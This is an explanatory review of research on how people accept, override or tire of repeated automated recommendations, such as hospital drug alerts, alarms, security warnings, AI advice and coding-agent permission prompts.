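# How people respond to repeated automated recommendations: acceptance, override and fatigue

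## What it means to accept or override a recommendation

Many people now receive automated recommendations dozens of times in a working day. Hospital software warns doctors about doses and drug interactions, writing tools propose the next phrase, and AI coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks by issuing commands on a computer) ask their users for permission before they act. The person can refuse each time. Researchers have studied how people respond to such recommendations for decades. A common worry in this research is that people who receive too many recommendations may stop reading them and either dismiss or approve them all.

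A doctor in an emergency department orders an antibiotic, and the software warns that the dose may be too high for a patient with poor kidney function. The doctor has already looked at the kidney results, has closed the same warning four times since morning, and closes it again without changing the order. Some alerts also come at a bad moment. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart. One of them had opened the chart with "a very specific goal", and the alert concerned something else.

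Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent shows a permission prompt, a request for approval to run a command. The programmer glances at it, approves, and approves the next one half a minute later. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, the company replaced the prompts with an automated check by default on its individual and team plans.

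In both scenes, the quickest click lets the work continue. The doctor's click overrides a recommendation, while the programmer's accepts one. Inattention therefore raises the doctor's override rate and lowers the programmer's. A response is habitual when the mere appearance of the recommendation triggers it. Habitual override and habitual approval may be much the same behaviour, even though they are recorded as opposites.

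A recommendation, in the broad sense used here, is any automated output that proposes an action or decision to a person who remains free to refuse it. The person accepts it by doing what it proposes, and overrides it by dismissing it, rejecting it or carrying on regardless. *On the alert*, a paper from a European workshop on drug-ordering software, describes an override in a hospital as the clinician proceeding without adjusting or cancelling the prescription. The acceptance rate is the share of all recommendations shown that users follow, and the override rate is the share they do not.

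### Four outcomes

Acceptance and override rates don't measure whether users were right. Judging that also requires knowing whether the recommendation was right. There are four possible outcomes, because a user can accept or override a recommendation that is either right or wrong.

| | User follows it | User overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Inappropriate override |
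| **Recommendation is wrong** | Mistaken acceptance | Justified override |

PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government-funded patient-safety website, describes a severe case of inappropriate override. A teenager in hospital received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts". Yet the primer also states that the vast majority of such alerts are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, illustrate mistaken acceptance with a programmer who accepts AI-written code containing a security hole, despite having the expertise to act differently.

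Filling in the table requires experts to judge each case. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) covers 382 drug alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. A panel of clinicians read the medical records and judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor responded appropriately. The panel judged only 28 alerts to be right, and doctors followed 13 of them and overrode 15. Of the 354 wrong alerts, doctors overrode 340 and followed 8, and the panel could not judge the response to the other 6.

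Doctors in that sample overrode 92.9% of alerts, and 340 of the 355 overrides were justified. The other 15 were inappropriate. They made up about 4% of overrides, but they affected about 54% of the 28 alerts that were right, and a hospital could truthfully report either figure. Neither describes the whole department, because the team deliberately chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. The 54% is also based on only 28 alerts, and the reviewers' agreement about the doctors' responses was only fair (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

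### Automation bias and calibrated reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. The clearest experimental estimate in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were simulated, so the study measured how radiologists treat what they take to be AI advice, and the drop in ordinary practice could be larger or smaller.

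The term also covers an error that is not in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who rely on automation overlook problems the system fails to flag. The system makes no recommendation in these cases, so acceptance and override rates do not include them.

Calibrated reliance means following recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. It takes two measurements, one for each row of the table. Write *p* for the share of recommendations that are right, *a* for the share of right ones that the user follows, and *b* for the share of wrong ones that the user follows. Then:

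acceptance rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

A perfectly calibrated user accepts recommendations at the same rate as they are right. If 90% are right, that user accepts 90%. Someone who rejects one in ten at random, without reading any, also accepts 90% overall, including 90% of the wrong ones.

The share of correct responses can rise even when users get no better at telling good advice from bad. This share is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which users accept right and wrong recommendations. If users become more compliant, so that *a* and *b* both rise by *d*, the share of correct responses changes by *d*(2*p* − 1), which is a gain whenever recommendations are right more than half the time.

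*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations were added to AI advice. The explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which participants followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall gain should not be taken as a sign that explanations helped people spot bad advice.

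A person may also agree with a recommendation without relying on it. The programmer who approves a command might have typed the same one unprompted. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance on AI advice. Ten used essentially the four-outcome table. Another ten had participants decide before seeing the advice, and scored only the cases where their first decision differed from it. This second design isolates the advice's influence better, but the procedure is rather artificial.

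A doctor who sees a drug warning has already made something like a first decision by entering the order that triggered it. With a permission prompt, the user seldom has a view about the command before the agent proposes it, so an approval is hard to interpret. Raees and Papangelis also found that most of the experiments scored each interaction separately, so how reliance develops over time remains under-explored.

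### What counts as an override

Even the simple override rate depends on a counting rule. The Seoul hospital's software shows a drug warning as a line of text under the order and requires no reply. Because of this, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), who studied the same system across the whole hospital in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, inferred the doctor's response from the order. They counted an override if the doctor left the dose unchanged after a dose warning or kept both drugs after an interaction warning. This rule is sensible for a silent alert, but it doesn't distinguish doctors who read the warning and disagreed from doctors who never noticed it. It also counts an acceptance if the doctor changed the dose for an unrelated reason.

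Other definitions of acceptance include clinicians who may not have followed the recommendation. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, in a network of New York health centres. They counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the order set (a ready-made bundle of orders) that the reminder highlighted. A clinician who opened the order set and closed it without ordering anything would therefore count as having accepted. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* also includes opening an order set among the "meaningful" clinical actions that mark a response.

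Override rates also depend on what is counted as one decision. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* counts successive alerts to the same doctor about the same drug for the same patient as a single order, on the grounds that they reflect one intention. If a doctor ignores three dose warnings and adjusts the dose at the fourth, the override rate is 75% when counted by alert and zero when counted by final order. Approval rates for coding agents have a similar problem. A user can tell the agent not to ask again about some kind of command, and those commands then produce no prompt and are left out of the approval rate.

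The rule for counting overrides can change the reported rate. Cha and colleagues reported an override rate of 61.9%. Park and colleagues later studied the same hospital's emergency department and noticed that doctors often withdrew an order after a warning, then entered the identical prescription again. They counted any such re-order within 48 hours as an override and found a rate of 92.9%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later study concentrated on frequently overridden alerts and the hospital had changed the supplier of its alert rules between the studies.

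The later sample allows a cleaner comparison because the doctors, patients and alerts are the same in both counts. The hospital's log classed 200 of the 382 alerts (52%) as overridden, a proportion that reflects how the team drew its sample. After the record review and the 48-hour rule, 355 (93%) counted as overrides. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore overrides.

### Alert fatigue has no agreed measure

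Researchers often treat a high override rate as a symptom of alert fatigue, which they broadly describe as a loss of responsiveness caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. They define the term differently, so a person could have alert fatigue under one definition but not another. *On the alert* defines it as a mental state that sets in when alerts consume too much time and energy. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition in which a physician responds less and less to one type of alert after repeated exposure to it. Ancker and colleagues call the concept poorly defined and distinguish two explanations for it, overload and desensitisation.

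In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed existing systematic reviews to find a usable measure of alert fatigue. The reviews covered alerts to clinicians who were free to decide how to respond. The team expected to find standard definitions, but only one of the 22 reviews they included gave an operational definition, meaning an explicit criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. This is a weak way to test whether alerts cause fatigue, because it measures the suspected cause instead of the effect.

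The other reviews reported various statistics without linking them to fatigue. Twelve of the 22 gave the number of alerts, ten gave override rates and ten gave acceptance rates, with some overlap. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and the underlying studies did not always explain how this was judged. A separate review of drug-interaction alerts, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), also found no consistent measure.

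Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, relative to an established baseline, after controlling for other factors that affect how clinicians engage with alerts. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Its clear advantage is that a doctor who learns to skip useless alerts would not be counted as fatigued, as they would be if fatigue were measured simply by a rise in overrides.

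This measure would require a lot of data. A hospital would need records from before fatigue set in, and enough later records to show that a fall had lasted. Experts would have to judge alerts and responses from both periods by the same explicit criteria. The Seoul panel judged only 382 cases, out of 39,286 alerts the department generated in less than a year. The hospital would also need to track workload, seasonal pressures and anything else that might alter responses. To validate the measure, researchers would have to check whether the falls coincide with separate signs of overload, desensitisation or distrust.

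The rate has to be split by whether the alert was right, which the proposal leaves open.

In the Seoul sample, the panel judged 353 of the 382 responses (92.4%) appropriate. Nearly all the alerts were wrong, so the doctors would still have scored at least 91.1% if they had overridden every alert without reading it. But the number of appropriate responses to the 28 correct alerts would have fallen from 13 to zero.

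Whatever definition they adopt, researchers studying repeated recommendations need to find out whether the acceptance or override rate changes as people see more recommendations, whether exposure causes the change, and whether decisions get worse. Logs are enough to measure a change in the rate if the counting rule and the mix of recommendations stay the same. But a trend alone is weak evidence that exposure caused the change, because software, staff and patients change over the same months. A comparison with people who are new to the recommendations would be stronger evidence. Cha and colleagues found that overrides at the Seoul hospital began to rise after about a year, but they had no comparison group of newcomers and did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate. The doctors may have been tiring of the alerts or learning which ones to ignore.

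## Why responses might change with repetition

A rise in overrides like the one at the Seoul hospital could also have causes other than fatigue and learning. People may stop noticing a familiar warning, lack time to read it, lose trust in it after false alarms, dismiss it out of habit, or become less alert towards the end of a shift. These causes would produce different patterns in the records and often require different remedies.

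### Desensitisation

A person can become desensitised to an alert without reasoning about it. Biologists call this process habituation: the response to a stimulus fades because the stimulus keeps recurring. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists its standard properties, most of which researchers have confirmed in animals from nematodes to mammals. The response drops steeply at first and then levels off. It drops more when the stimulus is frequent and less when it is intense. The response recovers after a pause in the stimulus, and a novel stimulus can restore it temporarily.

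Some of the decline in responses to a repeated stimulus can last for days or weeks, according to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, whose model links this lasting part to the setting where the repetition took place. In the simulations in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, a stimulus that returns after a short pause loses its effect faster than it did the first time.

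If doctors get used to hospital alerts as animals get used to a repeated stimulus, their responses to a new warning should fall fastest in the first weeks, even if the warning remains equally accurate. A doctor back from two weeks' leave should respond somewhat more often, but the rate should soon fall again. A new colour or layout should also help for a time, and Ancker and colleagues suggest changing an alert's presentation if desensitisation is a strong factor. However, a doctor's decision about a dose depends on far more than how a warning looks, so the animal findings may be a poor guide.

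### Cognitive overload

An overloaded doctor might respond well to any one of the day's alerts but cannot attend properly to all of them. Ancker and colleagues describe overload as receiving a lot of information without enough time or mental capacity to separate the relevant from the irrelevant. Overload depends on the doctor's workload at the moment, however long they have used the system. A busy clinic could overload a doctor in the first week of a job, while a doctor with ten years' experience might respond well on a quiet day. Removing uninformative alerts should therefore help immediately.

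Overload is hard to test for using alert volume alone, because frequent repetition also speeds up desensitisation. Patients with several illnesses make this harder, since they trigger more alerts and also take up more of the doctor's attention. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from desensitisation by also tracking responses to new reminders from the month of their launch.

### False alarms and learned distrust

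People may also learn from experience that an alarm is usually wrong, and respond to it less. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it with participants who were expecting an electric shock. Three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. One experiment put participants under time pressure to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour.

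Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) has a chapter on restoring a warning's credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, states that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as much to the next warning. This would be surprising if repetition alone made people respond less, because an explanation doesn't change how many warnings they have received.

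People's distrust of an alarm should therefore depend on how often it is wrong. Their trust should stop declining once they have a fair idea of the alarm's accuracy, and rest alone should not restore it.

Even a fairly good alert can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a real problem. An alert with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity fires correctly for 18 of them and wrongly for 98 of the other 980 patients. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 18 out of 116, or about 15.5%. A perfect user would override the other 98 alerts, an override rate of about 84.5%.

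For a problem that affects a share *r* of patients, and an alert with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the calculation is:

positive predictive value = *rs* / [*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)]

The predictive value in the example is low mostly because the problem is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same alert would fire correctly 180 times and falsely 80 times. Its positive predictive value would be about 69%, and a perfect user would override only 31% of alerts. Two departments with the same software and equally good doctors could therefore have very different override rates.

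Suppose doctors cannot tell which alerts are right. They should respond to every alert if missing a real problem is more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times as bad as responding needlessly, and otherwise ignore them all. Responding to some alerts at random does not help in either case.

### Probability matching

Many people respond to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms prove true, a pattern called probability matching. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, and about 10% responded to all or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), the doctoral dissertation behind this work, Bliss reports that the urgency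 of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly altered response rates.

A doctor who matched in the hospital example would act on about 18 of the 116 alerts. If the doctor picked them at random, they would include only about 3 of the 18 real problems. The doctor would respond correctly to about 74% of alerts, compared with 84.5% for someone who ignored them all. Yet the doctor's override rate would be 84.5%, the same as for someone who acted on only the 18 real problems.

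A group's average can look like matching even if few of its members match. If half the members ignored every alarm and the other half responded to every one, the group would respond to 50% of alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found something close to this. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Only the frequency of faulty containers differed between groups, and the alarm's sensitivity stayed the same.

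Of the 35 students in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and the other 16 responded to some. The groups' average response rates looked like almost ideal matching, in which people respond to the same percentage of alarms as are true. But the students who responded to some alarms tended to respond more often than matching would imply. When half the alarms were true, for example, they responded to 66%.

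It is unclear why Bliss and colleagues found so much more matching than Manzey and colleagues did. Manzey and colleagues gave their students 100 practice decisions with feedback and then showed them the alarm's true error counts. This may have encouraged the all-or-nothing strategy, which is best for someone who knows the odds and cannot check the alarm.

Response times also depend on how often warnings are true. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people responded quickly when most warnings were true, slowly when few were, and with a mix of speeds in between. The researchers judged these strategies essentially optimal given the experiment's bonuses and penalties, so a slow response to an unreliable warning can be a sensible use of attention.

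Doctors can usually check an alert against the patient's record, which participants in many of these experiments could not do. Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments in which students could inspect the underlying data before responding. Far fewer students ignored alarms outright, and checking was the most common response even when 90% of alarms were false. Students checked only slightly less when checking took twice the effort. But when the team gave students another task, ignoring alarms became more common again in the group with the least reliable alarm, where 3 of the 12 students ignored over 90% of alarms.

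Distrust and overload may reinforce each other. When alerts are usually wrong, people have a reason to skip them, and a heavy workload leaves less time to check each one.

### The missing cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers have training and responsibility that students in a laboratory lack. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in controllers' real work. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five control facilities. These alerts warn controllers that aircraft may come too close together, and 47% of them were false. Yet at facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close.

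Air traffic controllers often acted before the alert sounded. A controller who is already watching two converging aircraft doesn't need the alert, so distrusting it does little harm. The same may be true of a doctor who has looked at the kidney results before the dose warning appears.

The study is a limited test of the cry-wolf effect. It compared only five facilities, and just over half of the alerts were true, a level at which laboratory participants also respond fairly well. According to Manzey and colleagues, Getty's team found that most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true and slow when only 25% were. The air traffic findings therefore conflict less with the laboratory work than they first appear to, and they offer little evidence that people respond well to alerts that are right only a tenth of the time.

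Some air traffic systems produce mostly nuisance or false alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings and 62% of conflict alerts at facilities handling aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. The estimates were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they cannot independently show that controllers were right to ignore the alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. A cry-wolf effect would be more likely there, but researchers could hardly measure it with only two true alerts in 11 months.

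### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system also influences people when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it doesn't. Override rates measure only compliance. In the hospital example, they cover responses to the 116 alerts but not to the 884 silent cases, 2 of which involve a real problem that the system missed.

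In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. If an alarm never misses a problem, its silence is safe to trust, however many false alarms it gives. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people treat the two separately. In their experiment, 32 students steered a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. There were 40 failures in 80 trials. One group had an automated aid that caught all 40 but gave 32 false alarms, while another had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. A third group had a perfect aid and a fourth had none.

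Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the aid that missed failures responded to its true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true ones, and they steered worse than the perfect-aid group even while the aid was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge.

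These students agreed with 93% of true alarms and only 35% of false ones, so they weren't ignoring the alarm. Dixon and colleagues think the delay came from double-checking. Even so, the students were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry when both kinds of error were possible. Sixty students searched blurred images for a target digit. A red cue suggested that the digit was present, and a green cue suggested that it was absent. When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, students gave no weight to the green ones, even though 90% of the green cues were right. The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on responses to the red ones. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alarms on reliance, but they hadn't designed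 their experiments to detect one.

If the spillover is real, a doctor who distrusts a drug-checking system because of its false alarms may spend more time checking orders that triggered no alert. Override records don't include that time. The extra checking might also catch some of the problems that the system misses.

### Habit

Habits form through repetition. In the hospital example, a user who judges every alert correctly still dismisses about five of every six, and so gets plenty of practice at dismissing them. Habit can also raise the acceptance rate, as with permission prompts, whereas distrust should only lower it.

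A habitual response should become faster with practice and depend less on the recommendation's content. It may also continue after the original reason for it has gone. Suppose a hospital removes most of the wrong alerts but leaves the warning window unchanged. Doctors who had distrusted the alerts should start to heed them as they notice the improvement, but doctors with a strong habit might continue to click the window away. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) looked for a link between habit strength and dismissal in the records of 1,152 physicians.

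A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may or may not be acting out of habit. Dismissing an alert in less time than it takes to read suggests that the doctor did not read it in full, but an experienced doctor may need only the drug's name to know that the warning doesn't apply.

### Falling vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for a signal over a long period. If it falls during a shift, people should respond more slowly and miss more problems towards the end, then recover after a rest. The decline would start again each day, whereas a decline caused by habit or distrust would last.

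Manzey and colleagues' first experiment gives a little evidence against a rapid loss of vigilance. Each student completed two 100-decision blocks of about 13 minutes each. In the second block, correct decisions rose slightly and response rates depended more strongly on how often the alarm was true. Practice apparently outweighed any loss of alertness, but the two blocks together were much shorter than a hospital shift.

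### Learning which recommendations are useful

A doctor may learn that dose warnings for one drug are nearly always wrong while allergy warnings are usually right. The doctor would then respond less to the dose warnings only, whereas distrust would reduce the response to both. A doctor in the earlier example might follow all 116 alerts at first and gradually learn to recognise the 98 wrong ones. The override rate would rise from zero to 84.5% without the doctor missing any of the 18 real problems that the alert caught.

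Such learning is often incomplete. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants improved with practice and partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they responded to uninformative warnings throughout. Feedback probably matters too. Wiczorek and colleagues told their student participants after every trial whether they had been right, while a doctor who overrides an alert may never find out whether the decision was correct.

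Learning and desensitisation are not entirely distinct. *Habituation as optimal filtering* reproduces several features of habituation with a model of statistical inference, in which responses fade as a result of processing repeated stimuli efficiently. Still, desensitisation should reduce responses to a repeated alert whether or not it proves true, while a user who is learning should keep responding to true alerts.

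Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, raise another possibility, growing automation bias. A person who sees many correct recommendations may learn to accept them without checking, the reverse of learned distrust. They also define a habituation effect, the difference in outcome between long-exposed and first-time users at the same moment, but it measures only the combined result of all these processes.

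### Comparing the predictions

The table shows what each explanation predicts for alerts that users mostly override. "Fall" means that users act on a smaller share of alerts. Predictions with the same letter would look alike in override rates. A is a gradual fall that levels off, B is a fall as alert volume rises, and C is a fall as false alarms become more common.

| Explanation | Over time | With more alerts | With a higher false-alarm rate | Faster responses? | Recovery after a break? | Real problems caught |
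|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Fall, then level (A) | Fall (B) | No direct effect | No | Partial | Fewer |
| Cognitive overload | No change if load is steady | Fall (B) | No direct effect if volume is steady | Yes, if rushed | Yes, if load drops | Fewer at busy times |
| Learned distrust | Fall until users know the accuracy (A) | No change if accuracy is steady | Fall (C) | No, slower to act | No | Fewer |
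| Habitual override | Fall, then level (A) | Fall as practice builds up (B) | Indirect, through more practice at dismissing | Yes | Little | Fewer |
| Falling vigilance | Fall within each session | No direct effect | No direct effect | No, slower | Yes | Fewer late in a session |
| Learning which alerts are useful | Fall, then level (A) | No change if the mix is steady | Fall (C) | Yes, for familiar alerts | No, learning persists | As many or more |

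## Controlled experiments

Several of the explanations in the table predict the same gradual fall in responses, so records from everyday use rarely show which one is responsible. In an experiment, researchers choose the recommendations, know which ones are right and can randomly assign which people see which ones. If the warnings stay equally accurate throughout and people still respond to them less over time, a change in accuracy can't be the reason.

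### Desensitisation to security warnings

The most direct measurements of desensitisation come from studies of computer security warnings, such as a browser's message that a website may be dangerous. A group at Brigham Young University repeatedly showed people pictures of these warnings while scanning their brains. In an early study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second showing and fell further with later ones.

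Such a drop could mean that people get tired in a scanner, so Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, mixed in pictures that appeared only once. Their 22 participants saw 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screens six times each, in random order, along with 20 other software screens that they saw once. Activity in the visual areas and several other regions declined over the six showings. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screens, but their response faded at a similar rate for both. Alarming content apparently makes the initial response to a warning stronger but does little to slow its decline, although a study of 22 people could easily miss a small difference.

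Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people through a five-day working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Each day they viewed 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious each warning was. They saw every warning four times a day, and an eye tracker counted the points on which their eyes rested. The average number of points fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth.

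Participants partly recovered overnight. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. By the first showing the next morning, the count had risen by 0.37, about half the loss. This partial recovery fits desensitisation better than learned distrust or habit. Brain activity also recovered on the second, third and fourth days, but the team detected no recovery on the fifth. Recovery appeared to shrink over the week in the eye-tracking data, but not clearly in the brain data.

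Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time they were shown. They gained a symbol or a red background, or they jiggled or grew as they appeared. Attention to these warnings declined more slowly than attention to the unchanged ones, both within a day and across the week, but it did not recover more overnight.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

Someone may recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still obey it, in which case a fading brain response does no harm. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to measure what people did. They asked students to download, install and rank three apps a day on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. The apps came from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be included.

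Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting, so anyone who installed such an app broke the rule knowingly or carelessly. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, which is far more natural than 260. About 37% of the 7,248 warnings included a forbidden permission.

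At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the group whose warning always looked the same refused only 55%, so the rate of inappropriate override rose from 13% to 45%. A second group, chosen at random, saw a warning whose appearance kept changing and still refused 76% at the end.

The 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence of desensitisation. A new colour or animation should help users who have stopped noticing a warning, but it doesn't make the warning more accurate, so it gives users who distrust it no reason to change their minds. A day or more without warnings also roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden app, but this estimate is imprecise and reached statistical significance only on a one-sided test.

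The rest of the decline is harder to explain. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, and Vance and colleagues acknowledge that this could have produced a cry-wolf effect. They respond that this was true of both groups, yet refusals remained much higher in the group with varied warnings. This is a fair defence of the gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why refusals fell by 11 points even when the warning kept changing. Those students may have learned that the apps were harmless, or grown bored with a three-week assignment in which every refusal meant finding another app.

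Varying a warning also takes work. The researchers made 16 versions, half of them animated, and gave each student a new set of four every four days. Three weeks is too short to tell whether users would eventually stop paying attention to varied warnings too.

### When the advice is always right

Security warnings interrupt people who want to do something else. People may also grow less willing to accept advice from an AI, even though it offers help with the task itself. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept more advice from an AI that sometimes abstains, or withholds its advice.

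The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant answered eight questions about personal finance, such as how to invest a retirement account, in about 15 minutes. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they had been right.

Every question had two good answers among four or five options, and the AI recommended only good ones. When participants had already chosen one good answer, the AI could still disagree by recommending the other. Because all of its recommendations were good, bad advice could not have caused any loss of trust in the AI.

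One group received advice on all eight questions. The other group saw the message "No advice available" on two randomly chosen questions from questions three to six. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be valuable. On the last two questions, both groups received advice that differed from their initial answers, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

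| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill most highly. Abstention raised their acceptance by 15.1 percentage points and lowered everyone else's by 5.3. The 5.3-point drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016). Confidence seems to have mattered more than competence, since participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

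To see whether acceptance had fallen over time, Wolczynski and colleagues looked at experts whose first answer was wrong. Acceptance rates were similar at the start, at 56.7% in the group that always received advice and 60.6% in the abstention group. Once the groups' treatment differed, acceptance fell to 41.4% under continuous advice and rose to 67.2% with abstention. The final gap of 25.8 points was statistically significant (*p* = 0.013).

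The fall in acceptance under continuous advice is less certain than the gap between the groups. It had a *p* value of 0.082, and the whole analysis used 182 answers. The last two questions also came from a different set, and participants got only 62% of them right before seeing advice, compared with about 75% of the first two, so repetition may not be the only reason acceptance fell. This problem doesn't affect the gap, because both groups answered questions from the same sets.

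Disagreement may also have caused the gap. On the two questions where the AI withheld its answer from the abstention group, it told the continuous-advice group to choose the other good option, even if their own choice was fine. The continuous-advice group met about three disagreements in the first six questions, compared with about one for the abstention group. An expert who has twice been told to swap one good answer for another may reasonably start to ignore the AI. The researchers found that experts who met more disagreements were no less willing to accept advice later. But they had only 55 experts to compare, and the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one they wanted to explain.

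Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to cognitive burden, the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgement. Experts in the abstention group reported less burden than experts in the other group (2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale), while non-experts reported about 2.8 in both groups. But the researchers estimate that reduced burden raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point effect. Participants rated the burden after they finished, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had already decided to treat the advice.

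Withholding good advice reduced accuracy on questions three to six. Non-experts' final answers were 84% correct under abstention and 93% correct under continuous advice, while experts' were 82% and 85% correct. On the last two questions, experts did better under abstention, at 87% compared with 78%, although their first answers had been somewhat better too. Over these six questions, experts got about the same number right under either condition, while non-experts averaged nearly half a correct answer fewer under abstention. A working system would probably do better, because it would be designed to withhold its worst advice instead of choosing at random.

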